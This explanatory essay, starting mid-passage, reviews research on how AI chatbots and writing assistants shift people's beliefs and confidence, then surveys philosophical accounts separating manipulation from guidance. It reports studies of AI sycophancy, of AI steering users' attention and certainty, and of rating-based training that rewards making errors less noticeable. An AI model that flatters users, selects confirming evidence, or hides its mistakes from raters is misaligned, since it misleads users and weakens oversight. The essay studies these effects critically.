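Finally, the judge in this model knows exactly what a flag means. A much more capable speaker could present evidence that its listeners cannot assess, such as a long technical argument with a flaw that only an expert would find. They would then have to judge the speaker instead of the argument. The speaker could also reinterpret facts they already have, which the model's prosecutor cannot do.

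## Could AI change what people find convincing?

AI systems can change which considerations people notice and how certain they feel, at least during an experiment. No study has yet shown that years of use change how people judge evidence in general. Some researchers worry that AI systems and their users could learn from each other until both are confident of the same mistakes, but so far this has happened only in mathematical models and simulations.

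Suppose a resident is wondering whether the city should charge cars to enter the centre. A chatbot might persuade them to support the charge, which changes one belief. But it might also lead them to take a vivid anecdote more seriously than a traffic count, to trust the chatbot's summaries over the local newspaper's, or to think of air quality but not shopkeepers whenever traffic comes up. Those habits would carry over to questions the chatbot never discussed.

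Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, makes the difference more precise:

new odds = old odds × weight of the evidence

The weight of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who starts at even odds and gives a report a weight of 2 ends up at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If they come to give such reports a weight of 6, the same report raises the probability to 86%. Changing the weight affects every belief that such reports bear on, not just the one belief that supplying a single report would change.

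### New readings of old facts

A persuader can change how much weight listeners give to facts they already know by reinterpreting those facts. Economists call this model persuasion, where a "model" is an interpretation of the facts, not an AI model. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives the example of presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses and tell donors that New Hampshire is the contest that matters, which gives the donors a reason to ignore a result they already know.

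In their theory, the listener has a prior belief and a reading of their own, which implies how likely the known facts were. The listener adopts a persuader's reading if it makes those facts at least as likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. Let p be the prior belief in some claim. If the persuader's reading gives the facts a probability of a when the claim is true and b when it is false, then:

fit = p × a + (1 − p) × b

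new belief = p × a ÷ fit

Because a is a probability, it cannot be more than 1, so the new belief cannot be more than p ÷ fit. The listener also rejects any reading that fits worse than their own. Together these give a ceiling:

highest possible belief = prior ÷ probability that the listener's own reading gave the facts

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that the new mayor is competent. The voter also thinks that crime is equally likely to rise or fall in the mayor's first year, whether or not the mayor is competent, so the crime figures are no evidence either way. Crime falls. An ally of the mayor says that crime was certain to fall under a competent mayor but had only a one in six chance of falling under an incompetent one. On this interpretation, the probability of a fall was 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, the same as on the voter's original view. The voter accepts the ally's interpretation,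 and their estimate of the chance that the mayor is competent rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80%.

If crime had risen instead, the ally could have said that a competent mayor was bound to get more crimes reported, and the same arithmetic would have given 80%. The voter ends up at 80% whatever happens, although honest evidence should not move a rational listener's belief on average. The ally gets around that limit by choosing the reading after seeing the figures. Anyone who committed to the first reading in advance would have to accept that a rise in crime proved the mayor incompetent. The voter would then end up at 80% half the time and at zero the other half, for an average of 40%.

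People can even find a false reading more convincing than the true one. In another of the economists' examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who correctly treats all five alike gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. A persuader says that only the last three count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor prefers the false reading because the record is about five times as likely under it as under the true one. A longer record can help the persuader, because it has more points at which they can claim that everything changed.

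However, extravagant interpretations of the evidence fail to persuade. Suppose an investor thinks that 20% of funds are good and that 35% of funds have high returns. A broker can use one year of high returns to raise the investor's belief that a fund is good to 57% at most. Claiming that only good funds ever have high returns would not work, because then at most 20% of funds could have them, and the investor already thinks 35% do.

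Rival persuaders do not necessarily bring the listener closer to the truth. The ally's reading made the fall in crime 50% likely. An opponent could say that recorded crime always falls under incompetent mayors, because the police stop recording it, and never falls under competent ones. That reading makes the fall 60% likely, so the voter adopts it, and their belief that the mayor is competent drops to zero. The ally can reply with a milder claim that fits even better. The contest ends when someone says that crime was certain to fall under any mayor, because no reading can fit better. The voter is then back at the original 40%.

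Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this for listeners who will consider any reading of the facts. They call an outcome stable if no persuader could gain by changing only their own reading. With two or more persuaders, there is always a stable outcome in which the listener keeps their prior belief. Adding persuaders can also make an outcome in which the listener believes the truth unstable. Competition therefore tends to stop people learning from the facts. It also protects them from any single persuader, but someone who discusses the news with only one assistant doesn't have that protection.

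The listener in this theory is rather gullible, since they never think of a reading themselves and ignore the persuader's motives and advantage of hindsight. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold when the listener is somewhat sceptical. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) sketches a more stubborn listener, who gives up their own reading only when shown that it conflicts with the facts. Such a voter probably wouldn't change their mind at all, because a single year's figures can't refute the idea that crime is as likely to rise as to fall.

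AI could make this kind of persuasion easier, since a chatbot can produce a plausible reading of almost any set of facts in seconds. It also talks to people privately, and in the theory a persuader with a varied audience does better with private, tailored messages than with one public message. But the large persuasion experiments did not separate new interpretations from new information, so they don't show how much of AI's influence works this way.

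### Suggestions that steer attention

Writing assistants can influence people who never asked for an opinion. In a 2023 experiment, a biased assistant moved opinions of social media by about 13 points. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the assistant were also twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of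 the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. A list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before the writing task. The opinions of people who had AI help moved towards the assistant's position, while those of people who wrote alone did not move. Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. Roughly three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete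 may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within days.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such assistants affect the writing process. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People usually begin an essay by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a finished sentence appeared whenever they paused, so they considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. Many accepted anything they didn't object to, then reworded it and added examples from their own lives. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but wrote about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

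The participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. When it suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. For example, a suggestion would raise a writer's chance of mentioning addiction from 20% to about 50%. In the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

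These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had already typed, so someone about to discuss addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about it. The difference between the two versions of the assistant is better evidence, because the original researchers assigned them to writers at random. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive version wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world. Both groups' essays covered a narrower range of subjects than essays written without AI.

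This is the clearest evidence that AI can change which considerations people notice, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts when the assistant is off. *Playing with the dials of belief* makes a hypothetical argument about what might happen if such effects did persist in a widely used assistant. A company that made its assistant more soothing in political conversations might unintentionally make anger about policing seem less justified without changing how justified anger about taxes seems.

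### Agreement and certainty

A chatbot can make people more certain without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes how this can happen when a user states a hunch and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it rather than a representative sample. If the user assumes the examples are representative, each one will seem to confirm the hunch.

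Suppose 100 people are choosing between two explanations, A and B, and each gives A a 60% chance. Sixty of them tell a chatbot they suspect A, and forty say they suspect B. The chatbot sends each person one example drawn from the explanation they named. A certain kind of example turns up 90% of the time under A and 30% of the time under B. Everyone assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates correctly on that assumption.

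| Explanation named | People | Belief in A before | Average belief in A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| B | 40 | 60% | 37% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60% | 60% |

Both groups have become more confident in the explanation they happened to name. The average belief across the groups has not changed, and would not have changed whichever explanation was true, because the examples depended on what people said and not on the facts. With more examples, each person would approach certainty in the explanation they named, whereas an impartial source would have led everyone towards the truth.

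Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants learned that the sequence 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and tried to guess the rule over three rounds. During the task, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

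| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to flatter them, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than praise did. But no group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone.

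Agreement from an AI seems to have similar effects in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with an agreeable AI left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots about political questions made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

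*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 kinds, including how to invest money and how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to chat with an AI or decide without one. The AI was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% expected the AI to push those choices further apart.

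Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. On questions with a correct answer, people who used it were both more accurate and more confident. When the researchers made the AI even more agreeable, it no longer moderated people's choices, but those choices were no more extreme than the choices of people who had no AI. This shows that agreement pulls people towards their first impulse, though its effect was weaker than that of the information in an ordinary reply.

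The conflict with the number puzzle may arise from differences in what information the AI can add. In the puzzle, it controlled all the evidence and showed people only part of it. In an investment decision, it can mention a risk the user overlooked, even while praising their plan. A quarrel with a friend is closer to the puzzle, because the AI usually knows only what one side has told it. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that an early version of Cheng and colleagues' study compared an agreeable AI with a disagreeable one. That comparison doesn't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

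People may become surer of their views after talking to an AI simply because they have talked them through, not because the AI flattered them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they discussed a question with an AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between an objective AI and a sycophantic one.

### Growing trust

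If people come to trust AI more as they use it, they will give more weight to everything it tells them. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed read each suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began accepting suggestions without finishing them. One said the polished wording sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject. But three others became increasingly irritated by an assistant that did not share their opinions or style. These changes happened within a single short session, and 19 interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is.

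Relying on an AI can affect people's judgment even after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier set of experiments, participants classified images for a fictitious medical diagnosis with advice from a biased AI. They kept making the same kind of error when they did the task without it, though the experiments covered only one narrow task and a short time.

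People may come to trust an AI faster when it agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted agreeable models despite the harm to their judgment. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more agreeable when they can draw on earlier interactions. An assistant with a long memory could therefore become more flattering while its user becomes less careful.

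Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. People who used AI at least weekly became more moderate after its advice than other participants did, the opposite of what we would expect if regular use made people easier to mislead. But the researchers did not assign people to use AI regularly, so regular users may have differed from the others from the start. Researchers have also searched real chats for signs that users were handing over their judgment, but those chats have no comparison group.

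### Training on approval

Besides encouraging sycophancy, training on people's ratings can reward only what raters notice. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers each contain an error, and raters notice half of the errors and mark those 10 answers down. Training could reduce that number to 5 by halving the errors, or by leaving all 20 in place and making them half as likely to be noticed, with smoother prose or a more confident tone. The ratings would be the same either way, so training on them can reward a model as much for seeming right as for being right.

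The problem gets worse if the raters' standards shift. People who are used to fluent, confident answers may start to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, and their ratings would then train the next model to be even more fluent.

Users seem to reward agreeable behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on ratings may explain why GPT-5.1 gave confirming examples. They also list other possible causes, such as the model treating a request for help as a request to verify the guess, or favouring examples that kept the conversation consistent.

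People also seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-agreeable AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Commercial pressure may therefore keep chatbots about as flattering as they are now rather than make them more so. However, users can only object to flattery they recognise, and unnoticed errors would not lower a model's ratings.

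### When models learn from their users

Models learn from human writing and ratings, much of which now come from people who have used AI. Models and people could therefore reinforce each other's habits. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence.

They use a mathematical model with one AI and many users. Each user keeps gathering evidence of their own and also consults the AI, which forms its view from what all the users believe. The users take the AI for an independent source, so when their own opinions come back to them, they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. Whether the confidence grows or dies away depends on a simple product:

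number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust here is the fraction of each other's stated confidence that the AI and its users accept, so at 0.1 they count it at a tenth of its face value. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.05, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.25. Confidence then shrinks to a quarter each time it passes from the AI to its users and back, and everyone eventually finds the truth. If both kinds of trust are 0.2, the product is 4, and confidence quadruples on each round trip. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh whatever people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group is certain not to settle on the true value.

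The result is less alarming than it sounds. The theorem covers errors of any size, so a group that settled very close to the truth would still count as wrong. The product need not be large even in a big population, because people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would counteract the effect. The weakest assumption is that users never realise the AI learned from them, though many people probably don't think about this when they ask a question.

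To see the loop in ordinary language, the researchers used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question such as whether population decline is good for young people, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" without knowing that it had formed its views by summarising the group's own. On all four questions tested, opinions that began far apart converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely real people are to behave this way.

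The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing mainly on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among people who used GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when an updated model replaced an older one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

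Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An updated model may be better at some tasks than others, which would change what people use it for without changing what they believe. A narrower range of subjects in people's chats also doesn't show that they hold false beliefs that evidence can't change.

People seem to be picking up AI's verbal habits. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that speakers in academic videos used words favoured by ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Future models may learn from those recordings, which would complete part of the loop. But people can pick up a word without changing their opinions, and some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that AI helped write.

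### What a study lasting years would need

Most of the experiments above lasted minutes, and they measured opinions, confidence or the content of an essay. Kalla's eight-week experiment found almost no change in political attitudes, but it did not test whether people had begun to judge arguments differently.

A longer study would have to test people's judgment directly, without AI's help. Researchers could give people new evidence on an unfamiliar question every few months and record how much it changed their views. They could attribute the same claim to an AI, a newspaper or a doctor to see whether trust had shifted between sources. They could also ask people, before showing them any arguments, to list the considerations that mattered to them. A change in standards can be an improvement, as when someone learns to ask for sources, so some of the questions would need known answers to show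 whether people's judgment had become better or worse.

Finding a comparison group is harder, because few people would give up AI for years, and those who would are unusual. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, such as an ordinary one and one that always raises the best objection to what the user has said. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run such trials, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

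The study would also have to be large, since changes in standards are probably small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group at the end. If half the participants dropped out, it would have to start with about 12,600 in each.

Even that would not test the feedback loop, which involves the next model as well as the current user. To test it, researchers would need several separate communities, some with an assistant that learns from its users and some with one that does not. They would also have to run the study through several generations of models so that the loop could repeat.

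## What separates guidance from manipulation?

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. In the main accounts, a manipulator bypasses people's reason, tricks them, pressures them, hides the influence from them, or doesn't care whether they see good reasons for what they do. Guidance serves aims a person already holds. The person can inspect and question it, and it leaves them better able to judge for themselves.

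Any long-term study of AI's influence would need a distinction like this to tell whether an assistant had taught its users something or taken advantage of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something and has failed to persuade her with reasons. To manipulate her, he could charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. A good definition of manipulation would explain what these tactics have in common and why good advice is different.

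### Getting around reason

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative. This suggests that a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. A good example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a message flashes by too quickly to notice and the audience leaves wanting a Coke. Such advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation.

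Few of Irving's tactics are like this. Tonya would notice the nagging, think about it and perhaps decide that giving in was worth the peace. A broader version of the account therefore covers any influence that isn't rational. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But this version covers too much. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information, and a smart suit reveals little about what a job applicant is like on other days, yet neither seems manipulative. We could exclude the cigarette packet by counting some emotional appeals as rational, but we would then need a way to identify the manipulative ones, and the definition was supposed to provide that.

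In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate others even with good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose a man plans to tell his neighbour an outrageous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice, argues soundly and makes claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

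In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that most voters oppose her climate plans. She adopts popular policies on everything else, argues for them persuasively, wins, and starts cutting emissions. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even be the right ones. Manipulators care only about whether a reason works, so they will use a good one whenever it works best.

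Both examples look like manipulation, but the victims' reasoning may not have been as sound as Gorin suggests. The neighbour presumably thought the man meant well, and the voters thought the candidate cared about the policies she defended. Gorin argues that the neighbour had no real reason to distrust the man, since he would be gone before he could lie. But she was wrong about why he was helping her, and he had encouraged that mistake. Checking each of his statements for accuracy would not have revealed her mistake.

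### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting. The beliefs someone relies on should be true and relevant, their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting.

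Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the classic example of a manipulator. He uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, stirring up the jealousy that leads Othello to kill her.

Noggle's account explains why the same technique can be fair in one conversation and manipulative in another. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will feel as much concern as the speaker thinks the children deserve is using moral persuasion. But suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, hoping anxiety will make her give in. Jack is manipulating her, because her job has nothing to do with the decision.

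Noggle's account judges influence by the speaker's own standards, so a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not a manipulator, and neither is an advertiser who believes every word of the advertisement. Noggle accepts both conclusions and compares these people to someone who sincerely preaches that the Earth is flat, who is wrong but not lying. We can still condemn the racist for being a racist. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would make the racist a manipulator but would also mean that people could manipulate others through an honest mistake.

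Anne Barnhill's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, resembles Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. On her account, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably bad for that person. A salesperson who flatters a customer into buying a car they can't afford is a clear case. The added condition helps to exclude harmless white lies, but makes it harder to explain how people can be manipulated for their own good. Barnhill has since argued that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition is often less important than identifying what people find objectionable about a particular influence and asking whether it really is a problem.

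Trickery doesn't explain every tactic on Irving's list, because nagging and emotional blackmail can work without deceiving anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. On the pressure account, this is manipulation because the doctor has made refusing unpleasant, though not unpleasant enough to amount to coercion.

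Iago doesn't rely on pressure, so most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" would cover more cases but wouldn't explain why they belong together. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by causing mistakes. Tricks produce faulty beliefs or emotions, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. But giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake. Jongepier and Klenk point out in *Online manipulation* (2022) that pressure can create good reasons to comply. A patient who depends on a doctor's goodwill, for example, may be wise to comply to keep it.

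### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

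This account suits digital technology especially well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. But Susser and colleagues find it easy to imagine banks targeting advertisements for high-interest loans at people who desperately need money. Those people wouldn't know why they were seeing the advertisements at that moment.

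An open guilt trip is the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A son may know exactly how his mother is making him feel guilty, and visit her anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, and argue that once people notice an influence they can take it into account. But knowing about a guilt trip doesn't always weaken it, and the mother may never have tried to hide what she was doing. Some philosophers say instead that manipulators hide their intentions, but this doesn't account for a teenager who nags for a new phone, whose intentions are clear.

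Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators are trying to do and too little to what they neglect. In his view, a manipulator doesn't care whether their method helps the listener see good reasons for acting and act on them. To avoid manipulating someone, a speaker must use a method that does help in this way, and must be someone who would have chosen a different method if it didn't.

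This covers the guilt trip and the nagging teenager. It also covers Klenk's example of a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins an election with good arguments for protecting it. The arguments reveal reasons, but the politician chose them because they win votes. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

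Klenk does not require speakers to care about everyone's goals. A marketer can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the people who walk past, and without necessarily manipulating them. But a marketer who would have used a misleading poster if it sold better fails Klenk's test, even if the actual poster is accurate. The account therefore counts a lot of influence as manipulation, including much of what parents say to young children, though Klenk accepts that much of this influence is harmless. Jongepier and Klenk acknowledge that the account may be too far from what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation".

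Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to make AI more persuasive, and its scores did not depend on whether a draft helped the listener understand the issue. This comes close to the carelessness Klenk describes, but applying his account to AI first requires deciding whether a program can be careless.

### Doubts about a single definition

Perhaps no definition can cover every case. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that examples of manipulation resemble one another without sharing an essential feature. Cohen thinks they are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better when the influence is hard to see, exploits a psychological weakness, has effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what they would expect in the situation. Influence can therefore be more or less manipulative, with no sharp boundary.

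Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, and calls it a "lubricant" of social life. A host who uses a little charm to calm a nervous guest, for example, makes the evening easier for everyone. The main objection is that Cohen uses the word more broadly than most people do. Someone who says "You manipulated me" is nearly always making an accusation, and the host has done nothing to deserve one.

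In *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the law. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he warns about influences that guide people without giving them "a fair shot at making deliberate choices". This standard explains why it is wrong to hide a fee or invent a deadline, although people could still disagree about how much time and information a fair shot requires.

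Deciding that something is manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the person who planted it, most people would want the interrogator to do it. Marcia Baron holds that we should presume manipulation is wrong but allow for exceptions. In some cases nothing is wrong with it, as when a footballer fakes a pass. In others, such as the bomb case, it is still objectionable, but something more important outweighs the objection.

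### What guidance requires

Someone who never tried to influence people would avoid manipulating them, but wouldn't be a good guide. Baron describes manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. A person with the other vice withholds helpful advice, or lets a drunk guest drive home.

A good guide starts from what the other person wants to achieve. An honest salesperson might use accurate reasons to sell a car to someone who came in for a bicycle, but this is rational persuasion, not guidance, because the aim came from the salesperson. The aims that matter are the ones people hold on reflection, so a friend who offers a cigarette to a smoker who has decided to quit is not guiding them, even though the smoker wants one.

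The person should also be able to ask why the guide is saying something, get an honest answer and refuse the advice. Asking why is a useful test for appeals to emotion. An adviser can say "I told you about the market crash because you seemed to be ignoring the risk", and the explanation may make the story more useful, but one who said "I left out the charges because you might have hesitated" would lose the sale.

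Finally, guidance should leave people better able to judge for themselves. How much this matters depends on the subject. Satellite navigation may leave drivers less able to find their own way, and most don't mind. It would be much worse if years of advice left someone unable to form an opinion about their marriage or their vote without asking first.

Ordinary advice can meet all these conditions, and it is often better when the adviser knows the person well. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of sending a friend by a longer route because it passes a flea market the friend would enjoy. But the same knowledge also helps people who want to undermine someone's confidence, because they know which doubts will hurt.

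Teaching is harder to judge by the pupil's existing aims, because it often creates new ones. A child may start violin lessons only because a parent insists and end up loving music. Whether the pupil becomes more independent matters more. A good mathematics teacher shows pupils how to check an answer, which also lets them catch the teacher's mistakes.

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. A nutrition label is a nudge that gives people information, and Susser and colleagues don't consider it manipulative. They think placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative, since it is meant to work without people noticing. But they also think the benefits might justify it.

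An unavoidable influence can still be misused. Some defenders of nudging reply that a cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and that a surgeon has to describe an operation either as one that 90% of patients survive or as one that 10% don't. But passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other either, and this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. The cafeteria could put up a sign explaining its layout, and the surgeon could give both figures, which would bring these nudges much closer to guidance.

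Therapy shows that guidance doesn't have to consist of arguments. Someone may know that flying is safe but still be too frightened to board a plane, and a therapist can reduce the fear through gradual exposure. Noggle counts psychological conditioning as therapy, not manipulation, when it brings patients' desires into line with what they already believe they have reason to do. The therapist can explain the method in advance, and afterwards the patient can act on their own judgment.

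### Four ways to recommend a pension

Suppose a client wants a reliable income in old age and is choosing between two pensions. The Harbour plan guarantees a minimum income, while the Summit plan has lower charges but no guarantee. Harbour suits this client better, and an adviser recommends it in each of four versions of their conversation.

- **Open advice:** The adviser asks what the client wants, explains both plans, including Harbour's higher charges, and answers questions.
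- **Selected facts:** Everything the adviser says is true, but the adviser leaves out the higher charges because they might put the client off.
- **Justified fear:** The adviser gives the same information as in the open version. Because the client is shrugging off a real risk, the adviser also describes in vivid detail what a market crash just before retirement would do to someone with the Summit plan.
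- **Secret sponsor:** The adviser says exactly the same things as in the open version, but secretly receives a commission from Harbour, and would have recommended it to any client in whatever way sold best.

The table shows whether each version is manipulation according to each account.

| Account | Open advice | Selected facts | Justified fear | Secret sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
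| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the adviser thinks the commission is relevant |
| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Open advice is acceptable under all the accounts. The appeal to fear is doubtful only under the form of the bypassing account that treats every emotional appeal as a way around reason. Under the pressure account, nothing the adviser does in any version is wrong, because the adviser never makes refusing burdensome. If the adviser had phoned every evening until the client signed, that would have been manipulation under the pressure account, though it might not have been under some of the others.

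By most of the accounts, the adviser's selection of facts is manipulative even though each fact is true. Every adviser has to leave something out, since pension documents can run to dozens of pages. Leaving out the charges is manipulative because the adviser knows they matter to the decision and hides them for that reason. Many of the AI persuaders in experiments resembled this adviser, because researchers had told them to argue for one side. The comparison is weaker where participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as in the election experiments, because people who expect a one-sided case can look for what is missing.

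The accounts differ most over the secret sponsor. The client hears good reasons for choosing a suitable plan, so the bypassing account gives little ground for objection. But the adviser would still have recommended Harbour if Summit had suited the client better. The client got good advice by luck, and couldn't know this without knowing about the commission. Cohen would ask how manipulative the adviser was, and would give the secrecy more weight if the client had expected independent advice.

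The adviser's motives can matter even when the client knows about every payment. If the adviser told the frightening story only because frightened clients buy more, Klenk would call it manipulation, although the client would hear the same words whatever the motive. A transcript is therefore not always enough to identify manipulation. Noggle thinks it is usually so hard to know whether someone else is acting manipulatively that encouraging people to examine their own intentions makes more sense than punishing them.

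### For the person's own good

Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Few people would blame him, but it would still have been better to help her another way. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that Irving makes Tonya's goal his own but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

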